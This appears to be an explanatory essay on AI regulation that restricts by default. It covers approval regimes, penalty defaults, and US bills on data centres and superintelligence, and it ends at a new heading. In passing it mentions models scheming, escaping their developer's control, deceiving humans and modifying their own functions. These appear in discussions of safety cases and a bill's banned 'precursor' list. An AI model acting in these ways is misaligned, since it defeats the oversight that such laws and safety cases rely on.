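# Default-on restrictions in AI regulation: limits that apply unless a safety approval is granted

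## What does it mean for an AI restriction to apply by default?

A default-on restriction is a legal limit on training, using or releasing an AI system that applies without any further official decision. It ends only when a stated event occurs, such as the approval of a safety plan. Most business regulation is default-off, meaning that a company may act until an authority decides to impose a limit.

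German trade law contains both restrictions that apply by default and restrictions that officials must impose. Gutach's *Prohibition of business due to unreliability*, a notice from a German municipality, explains that anyone is free to carry on a trade and that the authorities may forbid an unreliable person to continue. Some trades need a licence, and there the authorities revoke the licence instead. An unreliable trader ends up in much the same position either way, but only a trader who doesn't need a licence may open for business before an official has looked at the case.

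A restriction is default-on if the activity it covers would be unlawful the day after the law comes into force, even if no developer had filed a document, no official had signed one and no agency had published a rule. Some legal scholars call this "unlawfulness by default". The test concerns only lawfulness, not whether developers would obey the law or a court would uphold it.

Whether a restriction applies by default is also separate from how severe it is. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a very strict regime in which states prohibit training above a set size and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. But the paper focuses on how governments can keep the capacity to impose such a regime in case they later decide that further development poses unacceptable risks. No limit applies until then, so the policy is default-off, however strict the regime would be. A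 default-on restriction can be mild, such as a rule that a developer must submit a form before starting.

The usual labels also do little to show whether a restriction applies by default. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, defines "license" to include approvals, registrations, charters, statutory exemptions and other forms of permission, as Biber and Ruhl (2016) point out in *The Permit Power Revisited*. An index of AI governance capacity, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), scores approval, licensing and filing requirements as one item, and separately scores whether an authority has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024. This usefully separates standing requirements from interventions, but it groups filing requirements with approval requirements, which have opposite results when the regulator does not respond.

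### Models, compute and release

During training, a developer runs data through a model on specialised chips to set its weights, the huge collection of numbers that determine its behaviour. For the largest systems this takes months. The restrictions mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving such models, uses roughly that definition. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) add danger to the definition, describing a frontier model as one trained on broad data, highly capable, and possibly able to do things that pose severe risks to public safety. They include models that only might be dangerous because many of their proposed precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They also concede that the definition is too imprecise for a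 statute.

Legislators have therefore turned to a countable measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that people often discover what a model can do only after its training or even its release, whereas a compute threshold can prompt checks before training starts. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2 took about 2×10^21 operations and GPT-4 about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while the former US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26. GPT-4 is therefore at twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the US one. Compute is an imperfect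 proxy for capability. Belfield's own scheme assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models, and Belfield grants that large gains in algorithms would weaken the case for it.

Release means that people outside the company can use the model, through a chatbot, a paid API or a download of the weights. Internal use means that the developer's own staff or software runs it. A company can use a powerful model internally for months without the public seeing it. *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, first among the difficulties its scheme would face.

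### The five parts of a restriction

Suppose a developer called Fennick wants to train a model with 3×10^26 operations and release it later the same year. Suppose also that, from 1 January 2028, a statute prohibits anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or releasing one, until the national AI authority has approved a safety plan for it. The authority has 90 days to decide.

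The trigger is whatever brings the restriction into force. Here it combines a date with a threshold, and Fennick's run is three times over the threshold. A trigger can also be an event, such as a serious accident. For the restriction to apply by default, the trigger must work without an official's decision. If the statute said that the limit begins "when the minister declares a danger", Fennick would be free to train until the minister acted, so the restriction would not apply by default, despite its strict wording.

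The default limit is what the law forbids or caps when a developer has no approval. Without approval, Fennick may not train a model using more than 10^26 operations or release one of that size, but it may train smaller models. If the legislature had restricted only release, Fennick could train the large model and let its own engineers use it indefinitely. A limit can also apply to work that comes before training. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) considers laws that restrict AI research itself.

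The exit condition is what must happen for the limit to end. For Fennick, it is approval of a safety plan, a document that sets out the risks of its work and how it will manage them. A stricter law might demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system or activity is acceptably safe. Belfield notes that nuclear power plant operators already have to produce safety cases, and suggests that AI developers might do so before a large training run. A law can also set more than one exit condition. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer first needs authorisation to train a model. While training proceeds under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each of them. The developer gets a second approval, for deployment, only if the results meet those requirements.

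An exit condition can be as simple as filing a form. A factory needs a permit to discharge waste into American waters, but if a general permit covers its type of discharge, it usually submits a "notice of intent" and may then begin without government review. The restriction is still default-on because the factory may not discharge waste until it submits the notice. A safety plan, however, need not be an exit condition. California requires large frontier developers, perhaps five to eight companies, to write and publish one, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes penalties for violations. A company that publishes its plan does not have to wait for an official to approve it.

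The decision-maker is the person or body whose act satisfies the exit condition. For Fennick, this is a regulator. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a proposal on the government's own use of AI, it is the US Congress. A default rule would forbid certain government uses of AI. The president would submit a detailed plan for a particular system, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to exempt it. The prohibition would stay in place for everything else.

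A body can test models without having the power to decide whether they are released. The main American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for the centre to evaluate models before the public can use them, often with their safeguards reduced or removed. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to block a release.

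Later federal measures were also voluntary. An executive order by President Trump called for voluntary government access to models before release but, as Quartz (2026) reported, did not make review mandatory. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent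 leader and had stopped publishing its research. Under the federal arrangements, Fennick may still lawfully release the model even if CAISSI never tests it.

The last part is the clock, meaning the dates and deadlines in the law and what happens when one passes. Fennick's statute gives the authority 90 days but omits what happens if it misses the deadline, which is a serious gap. *Certified Safe* recounts that the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a new drug, and that Congress lengthened this period to 180 days in 1962. Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer could begin selling if the agency had not refused its application in time. Deadlines can also apply to the people who write the rules. A backstop date is the last date on which a rule takes effect, even if the condition meant to start it has not occurred.

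### Three failures to act

"Nobody does anything" covers at least three failures. Fennick may not file a plan. It may file one that the regulator never decides on. Or the agency or legislature responsible for writing the safety rules may never do so, leaving nobody sure what a plan must contain. A law can respond to each failure differently, and five common types of regime do.

Under an ordinary ban order, the authority may prohibit a particular training run that it judges dangerous. Under a notification duty with a waiting period, Fennick must announce the run and wait, say, 90 days, then may begin unless the authority has objected. Under deemed approval, Fennick must apply for permission, but the application counts as approved if the regulator misses its deadline. Under approval regulation, Fennick must wait for an actual approval, however long that takes. The FDA now handles drugs this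 way, and the Federal Aviation Administration handles new types of aircraft this way. A moratorium of the kind compared here bars every run above the threshold until safety rules exist.

The table shows whether Fennick may lawfully start its training run, assuming that the filing duty in the three regimes that have one begins only when the agency has published its filing rules.

| Regime | Fennick files nothing | Fennick files, but the regulator never decides | Nobody writes the rules |
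|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ban order | May train | May train | May train |
| Notification with waiting period | May not train | May train after 90 days | May train: the duty has not begun |
| Deemed approval | May not train | May train once the deadline passes | May train: the duty has not begun |
| Approval regulation | May not train | May not train | May train: the duty has not begun |
| Moratorium until rules exist | May not train until rules exist; then the rules decide | May not train until rules exist; then the rules decide | May not train, for as long as this lasts |

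The rows for the waiting period and for deemed approval are alike, but Fennick's legal position on the ninety-first day differs. After a waiting period, the authority has only not objected, and if it also has the power to issue ban orders, it can still ban the system the following week. After a deemed approval, Fennick holds a permission that the authority would have to revoke.

Proposals often move between the rows. Belfield sketches a path where developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance. For releases, developers would start by sharing test results, and later a regulator could refuse deployment. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish more sharply between a supervisory authority that identifies and sanctions breaches of safety standards and a licence requirement for deployment and perhaps for development.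 Under a supervisory authority alone, a developer that meets the standards can start without permission.

### Default-on towards one failure, default-off towards another

The table shows that calling a restriction "default-on" is incomplete without saying whose inaction is meant. Under deemed approval, the restriction stays in place if the developer files nothing but lifts if the regulator misses its deadline. Under approval regulation, the regime people most readily think of as strict, the restriction stays in place in both cases but, on the table's assumption, does not hold if the agency never publishes its filing rules.

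That last result depends on a single clause. If the statute required an approval from 1 January 2028 whether or not the filing rules were ready, Fennick would need an approval it had no way to apply for, and it could not lawfully train. The same change would reverse the third column for the waiting period and for deemed approval, because the 90-day period cannot start until Fennick files, and it would have no way to file. Deemed approval would then let Fennick train when the regulator was slow to review its filing, but not when the filing rules were late.

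By contrast, the moratorium holds firmly until the rules are in place, then ends regardless of what they contain. If the new rules only created a power to issue ban orders, Fennick could start its run the next day without filing anything.

Legislatures can also fail to act when a law is due to expire. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes binding federal rules for a handful of frontier developers, and the whole plan would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did nothing, those duties would end, whereas under the Institute for Law & AI's proposal the prohibition would stay in force.

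## Why make restriction the default instead of relying on enforcement?

Governments can already punish a company whose product does harm, so anyone who wants to forbid AI work in advance has to explain why punishment isn't enough. Advocates usually argue that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and that enforcement mostly begins after something has gone wrong, when some of the damage may be permanent. If the law instead holds a model back until someone shows that it is safe, delay costs the developer money. In their view, this gives a reason to produce the safety evidence to the developer, who is best able to do so.

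Compulsory testing before release would deal with much of this without a default restriction. The default restriction matters when the tests are late or inconclusive, or never happen. Somebody then has to bear the burden of that uncertainty, and supporters of a default restriction think it should be the developer.

### Enforcement usually starts late

A developer can observe its model during training and run experiments on it, while a regulator sees mostly what the developer sends. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers give consistent and sufficient information. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue that AI developers also often have vastly more resources than the authorities that supervise them.

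American state laws narrow the gap partly by making developers report incidents, though the reporting deadlines start only once an incident has occurred. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review reports that California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

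Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. California's maximum penalty for one violation is well under 1 per cent of that. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. The comparison makes their argument look slightly stronger than it is, because California's penalty is for failures to publish and report, and a developer whose model hurts people may also have to pay damages. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and damages can't bring back people who have died.

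Late enforcement also depends on someone noticing the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI discusses several incidents, including one involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. It warns that similar events could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the reporting duty in light of its purpose.

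Once many people use a product, withdrawing it also does harm. Malgieri and Pasquale cite Italy's data protection authority, which acted in early 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then against ChatGPT. They think both orders were justified but argue that users who depended on the systems suffered distress, so the regulator risked hurting people whether or not it acted. They support this with two news reports, one about companion chatbots that had suddenly begun to reject users sexually, which is thin evidence that the orders themselves did much damage. The broader case against relying on later enforcement is stronger, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies. Similarly, American officials in 1937 couldn't recover a poisonous medicine in time to prevent more than 100 deaths.

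### Who has to prove what

Malgieri and Pasquale observe that policymakers now tend to presume a company's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They propose reversing this presumption, which they call "unlawfulness by default" in an earlier working paper, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). A developer would first assess its system's risks and certify the result itself. If the assessment showed a high risk, the system would be unlawful until a strict authority, such as a data protection agency, approved it. The developer would have to show that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

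The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose Fennick's tests neither show that its model could help someone build a biological weapon nor rule it out. Fennick may release the model if the authority must prove danger before banning it, but not if Fennick must first prove safety.

Shifting the burden of proof to companies doesn't by itself create a default-on restriction. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes whoever controls the processing of personal data responsible for demonstrating compliance. Malgieri and Pasquale read this as a presumption that automated decisions are illegal until the company justifies them, but they acknowledge that the GDPR requires no prior authorisation for high-risk processing. A company can therefore start processing data and have to prove its case only when somebody challenges it, perhaps years later. Their licensing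 proposal would require that proof before the product goes on sale.

A licence could also allow one use of a system and leave the rest forbidden. Researchers studied people who had searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease, and found tremors in their mouse movements that only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would let health care providers apply for a licence to use such signals for early diagnosis. A company that wanted to discriminate against these people would get no licence, so it could not lawfully infer the disease from their mouse movements.

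Most of their examples come from credit scoring, hiring and facial recognition. The checks for these are fairly concrete. For example, an authority can examine whether a credit-scoring system uses race or religion. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether a frontier model would escape its developer's control. Their argument about who should bear the burden of proof therefore applies more readily to frontier AI than their confidence that developers can meet it.

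They also don't want licensing to replace enforcement. They would add audits, renewals and ordinary legal action, because a company could promise to meet the standards and then abandon them once it has its licence. They accept that the scheme may look unworkable now, and would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example systems that affect more than a million people.

### Harsh defaults that draw out information

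The claim that delay should fall on the better-informed party draws on a theory from contract law. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a miller sued a carrier that had delivered a crankshaft late while the mill stood idle. The English court refused to award lost profits unless the carrier had known that a delay would keep the mill idle. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called this rule a "penalty default", meaning one that is deliberately worse for one side than what the parties would have chosen. It gives a miller with a lot to lose a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, so the carrier can charge more or take more care. If courts awarded lost profits automatically, the miller could keep quiet and leave the carrier with a risk it didn't know about.

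*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) extends the idea to public law. A regulatory penalty default imposes a harsh rule that companies can escape by winning approval for an acceptable alternative. This leads companies to disclose what they know, and may also lead them to produce new information. Producing new information matters more for AI, because much of the evidence about a model doesn't exist until its developer runs the experiments.

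Karkkainen's main example is California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986. Businesses must warn anyone they expose to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, unless they can show that the risk is insignificant. For carcinogens, that generally means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. The law requires a "clear and reasonable" warning but doesn't define one, so a business that relies on newspaper notices can't be sure that a jury will accept them. It can avoid that uncertainty by staying below a numerical limit, but only if a state agency has set one for that chemical. Businesses therefore had a reason to want limits and to supply the data needed to set them.

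Under Proposition 65, California set nearly 300 limits, and by one 1997 account nobody had challenged any of them in court. David Roe, who helped write the measure, credits it with an 85 per cent fall in the state's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 per cent nationally. Roe is not a neutral source, and Karkkainen notes that conventional rules and a federal register of toxic releases may explain part of the fall. Proposition 65 also never stopped a factory from operating while the agency worked on a limit, so a ban on AI training or release would impose a much heavier penalty for missing information.

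The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to harm listed animals, which can rule out building on their habitat, but since 1982 landowners have been able to go ahead if the government approves their conservation plan. For years few applied, because plans were expensive and enforcement was too patchy to stop quiet violations. In the 1990s the Interior Department used the prospect of listing a songbird, the California gnatcatcher, to threaten development across parts of three counties, and developers and local officials began to negotiate. By September 2001 more than 360 plans covered 30 million acres across the country. The default restriction had been equally harsh on paper throughout, but landowners disclosed little information until they expected the government to enforce it.

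Some landowners thought the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the two are hard to distinguish. An AI authority with the power to delay a release could likewise demand concessions unrelated to safety, unless the statute listed what it may ask for.

The EU already uses a very mild version of this approach. Developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. According to EU guidance quoted by METR, companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will understand less about how they comply. That prospect was not enough to persuade Meta, which declined to sign.

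Legal scholars disagree about how widely the theory applies. The symposium issue that carried Karkkainen's article, Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Issue 3* (2006), also contains Eric Posner's "There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law" and a reply by Ayres that begins "Ya-Huh". Adler, in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999), objects that the theory assumes the losses from a breach are certain, when they depend on chance. This narrows the conditions under which the harsh rule works. An AI developer is in a worse position than the miller in *Hadley* because the developer knows less about what its system does.

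*Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) finds that penalty defaults create only a weak incentive when the penalty falls equally on all competitors and customers end up paying for it. This is a reason to lift restrictions for one developer at a time. A developer that can win approval while its rivals wait has a strong reason to produce safety evidence quickly. If a moratorium lifts for everyone at once, the evidence one developer pays for helps its rivals just as much.

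Another worry is that incumbents can afford company-by-company approval and newcomers can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a safety case may require many experiments and expensive monitoring, and that the developer can't use its model for anything the case doesn't cover. A developer whose safety case covers only AI research, for example, could not let its model run a pharmaceutical company, however lucrative that might be. Malgieri and Pasquale propose lighter duties for small companies, although they admit that a start-up can sell a risky product. They also suggest that existing applications might count as already licensed, which would give incumbents another advantage.

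The worry is weaker at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American developers there, and a newcomer needs hundreds of millions of dollars before it has a model to submit for approval. The worry grows if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, because the rule then covers smaller companies.

### When nobody can supply the evidence

Penalty defaults rest on the assumption that the restricted party can get the missing information with enough effort or money. A landowner can do so by counting the birds, but Fennick may have no way to show that a model it hasn't trained yet will be safe.

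Other industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists uses in healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine-learning systems in cars, and stresses that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. Safety cases for frontier models are newer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind safety case which claimed that scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, could not cause severe harm inside Google. That argument depended on Google's own oversight, which the model's customers don't get. The paper's authors know of no safety case showing that a model would be harmless in every setting because it is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues the aims its developers intend.

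*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single project to build very advanced AI, which would need a robust safety case before passing each of several thresholds. The paper concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training. Applied literally, such a rule would ban the training run permanently, because only the run itself could produce the missing evidence.

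Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the same ignorance but conclude that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to gather evidence. They describe the nature of dangerous model properties as "murky and contested" and doubt that government has the technical expertise to keep up. Their argument counts against making the end of a restriction depend on tests nobody has, but not against requiring approval as such, since they take no position on how strict the requirements should be.

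If nobody can show that a training run is safe, a default restriction amounts to a ban. Supporters can accept that ban when the possible harm is extreme, or they can ask for less evidence at each stage, as *Certified Safe* does with its separate approvals for training and deployment. The training approval depends on a timeline, estimates of how capabilities will progress and verified security measures, all of which a developer can supply before the model exists. This is more practical than a ban, but it lets training begin on estimates, and *Certified Safe* counts the design of reliable safety experiments among its main unsolved problems.

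### What a missed decision costs

Suppose Fennick's model is ready, but the authority has not decided whether to approve it. Let p be the chance that the model is unsafe, H the harm an unsafe model would do before anyone could stop it, B the monthly benefit of a safe model, and D the number of extra months a safe model would wait under a default restriction. Assume an unsafe model brings no benefit, and the restriction lasts until somebody correctly establishes whether the model is safe.

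If the default is release, the expected cost is pH. If the default is restriction, the expected cost is (1 − p)BD, since the wait wastes something only when the model is safe. Restriction therefore costs less when

pH > (1 − p)BD

With invented values of p = 2 per cent, H = $50 billion and B = $0.3 billion, release costs $1.0 billion on average. A restriction that lasts three extra months costs slightly less, at $0.88 billion, but one that lasts twelve months costs $3.5 billion. The break-even point is about 3.4 months. A twelve-month wait would be worthwhile only if the chance that the model is unsafe exceeded 6.7 per cent.

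H covers only the harm that enforcement comes too late to prevent. If officials could react fast enough to prevent three-fifths of that harm, H would fall to $20 billion and release would cost $0.4 billion, less than even the three-month wait. The case for restriction therefore depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If H instead includes the end of civilisation, it outweighs everything else unless p is tiny, and the answer then depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

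The value of p should also reflect undecided cases specifically, since these may be unusual. A model whose approval is late because the test results look worrying is riskier than one whose approval is late because half the authority's staff have left.

Opponents can accept the formula and still distrust the officials who would apply it. Officials who want to avoid blame will underrate B and let D grow, because a harmful release leads to an inquiry with known victims, while nobody can identify the patients who missed a treatment that AI might have found without the delay. Malgieri and Pasquale believe the bias favors release instead, because jobs and growth are easier to quantify than discrimination or disinformation. Both sides may be right about different harms. People rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn of the bias, but everyone would notice a catastrophe, so the opponents'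 argument is stronger for frontier AI. A law could offset the bias by requiring the authority to publish how long each application has waited and an estimate of the benefits lost during the wait.

Foreign competition can also reduce the benefit of a restriction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal policy built around winning the AI race, particularly against China. If a foreign company would soon release an equally dangerous model, a domestic restriction prevents only part of the harm, and the country still loses the model's benefits. If foreign developers are years behind, the restriction prevents nearly all of the harm during that time.

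The choice of default makes a direct difference only when the authority misses its deadline. If the chance of that is m, the direct advantage of restriction is m[pH − (1 − p)BD]. With m at 10 per cent and the invented numbers, restriction saves an average of about $12 million for the three-month wait and loses an average of about $250 million for the twelve-month one.

But the argument from penalty defaults is that the default changes m, which the formula treats as fixed. Fennick gains by answering questions slowly if a missed deadline means release, and quickly if it means restriction. Suppose the authority misses half its deadlines under a release default and only a tenth under a restriction default. The expected cost is then $0.5 billion for release and $0.35 billion for restriction, even with a twelve-month wait.

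Restriction becomes the more expensive default if the agency causes the delay. Restriction doesn't give an understaffed agency more staff, and if the agency misses half its deadlines under either rule, restriction costs $1.76 billion and release costs $0.5 billion. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest paying for the staff with licence fees, much as drug companies' fees partly fund the FDA.

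## Which AI laws and bills restrict first and permit later?

No US federal law makes AI developers in general wait for a safety approval, but three bills in the current Congress would restrict first and permit later. One would stop the construction of data centres, another would ban superintelligent AI and pause the training of large models, and the third would forbid developers to release a large model unless they take part in government testing. Any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

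In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill that would have created a federal agency and required developers of the most powerful AI systems to get a permit from it. The bill never became law.

Two restrictions of this kind have taken effect. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that the public can use. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic AI models.

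### A building ban that only Congress can end

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. No agency would first have to write a rule or find a danger. The ban would also cover work already under way, so a company with a half-finished site would have to stop construction.

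The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also covers any site with more than 20 megawatts of power capacity and either liquid cooling or the ability to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. This second test applies regardless of what the site is used for, so it could also stop a large scientific supercomputer. Connected sites under common ownership count as one, so a developer can't get under the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a 60-megawatt project into four neighbouring buildings.

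The bill doesn't restrict models. Fennick could start training its 3×10^26 model in an existing data centre the day after enactment and release it later that year. The moratorium would affect it only when it needed more computing power, or perhaps newer chips, since the bill doesn't define "upgrading" and counts server racks as part of a data centre. The moratorium would therefore slow the industry's growth but do little to stop companies from training a dangerous model on the chips they already have.

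To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release. The laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the gains from AI and include policies to prevent job losses. They would have to bar new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and give nearby communities the power to reject them. One of the laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

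Only the first item concerns the safety of AI products. A developer with excellent safety evidence still couldn't build until Congress had settled its disputes about labour and energy. Boardman's objection to penalty defaults that fall equally on all competitors also applies here, because the restriction lifts for all companies together and none can free itself by showing that its own work is safe. The industry does gain a strong reason to lobby Congress, either for the listed laws or for a repeal, which a later Congress could pass without meeting any of the conditions.

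If Congress followed the list, an approval regime for AI products would replace the building ban. That regime would also be a default-on restriction, but it would cover the release of models, which the building ban does not restrict.

The bill sets no fine or prison term. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. Losing future permits might worry a company that builds data centres all over the country, but it is a weak threat to one that needs a single site finished quickly. The bill has been with the Senate's commerce committee since its introduction.

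The bill also addresses the objection that construction would move abroad. Its findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had both said they would support slowing down if others did too. The commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. Since few countries, if any, have laws on everything in the list, the ban would cover most of the world. Companies may keep exporting until the secretary imposes the ban, so it isn't default-on in the strict sense.

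### The superintelligence bill

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which does restrict models. The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, where it went to the oversight committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate version went to the commerce committee. The bill contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and an approval system that would follow the pause.

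The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, and no plan, test or licence would make such a system lawful. The bill defines superintelligence as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could work out how to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, and then do so (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The sponsors narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains". The later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording might well have covered models already on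 sale, since a model can match people in many domains without exceeding them in most domains.

But the bill also includes a much broader ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

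Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading developers' current models. The magazine is hostile to the bill, but the sponsors' press release supports its reading, saying that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research and development. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

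The sponsors' partial answer is that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might keep a model by removing the forbidden ones. That seems feasible for some narrow skills, such as knowledge of nerve agents. It is much harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming and running experiments. A model that could no longer help with AI research would probably be worse at ordinary software too.

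The pause is the default-on restriction because it begins automatically and has an exit condition. It would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Fennick's planned training run would use thirty times that many. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems during the pause, and from deploying any they had not yet released. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model. Unless the law made an exception for repairs, a developer could not retrain a released model to fix a security flaw, and would have to leave the flaw or withdraw the model.

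The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Developers control neither condition, because Congress would have to fund the department, and officials would have to hire its staff and write the rules. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer can earn permission to train with its own evidence, but Fennick could not shorten this pause that way. "Fully staffed" is also a strange condition for a legal deadline, since few government departments ever fill all their posts, and an opponent of AI development could keep the pause going by pointing to the vacancies.

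After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Roll Call reports that the department's rules would have to make companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. This is close to the two-stage system in *Certified Safe*, except that the first stage appears to depend on the company's charter and its submission of a plan, and the department judges the model itself at the second stage.

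The pause complements the approvals by covering the gap that approval regulation can leave when an agency never publishes its filing rules. If the department never writes its rules, the approvals can't begin, but the pause stays in force.

The precursor ban fits less well because, if it still applied after the pause, the department could approve only models with none of the six characteristics. Most of today's strongest models can deceive people or speed up AI research, so the department might be able to approve few frontier models. How officials and courts interpret "could lead to" and "capacity" would largely determine whether the bill amounts to a licensing scheme or a lasting ban on frontier AI.

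People who recklessly violate certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so prosecutors would not have to show that a researcher meant to build a forbidden system. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

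The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the AP report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* in the Los Angeles Times. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was needed. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Reason notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

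### Testing without a pass mark

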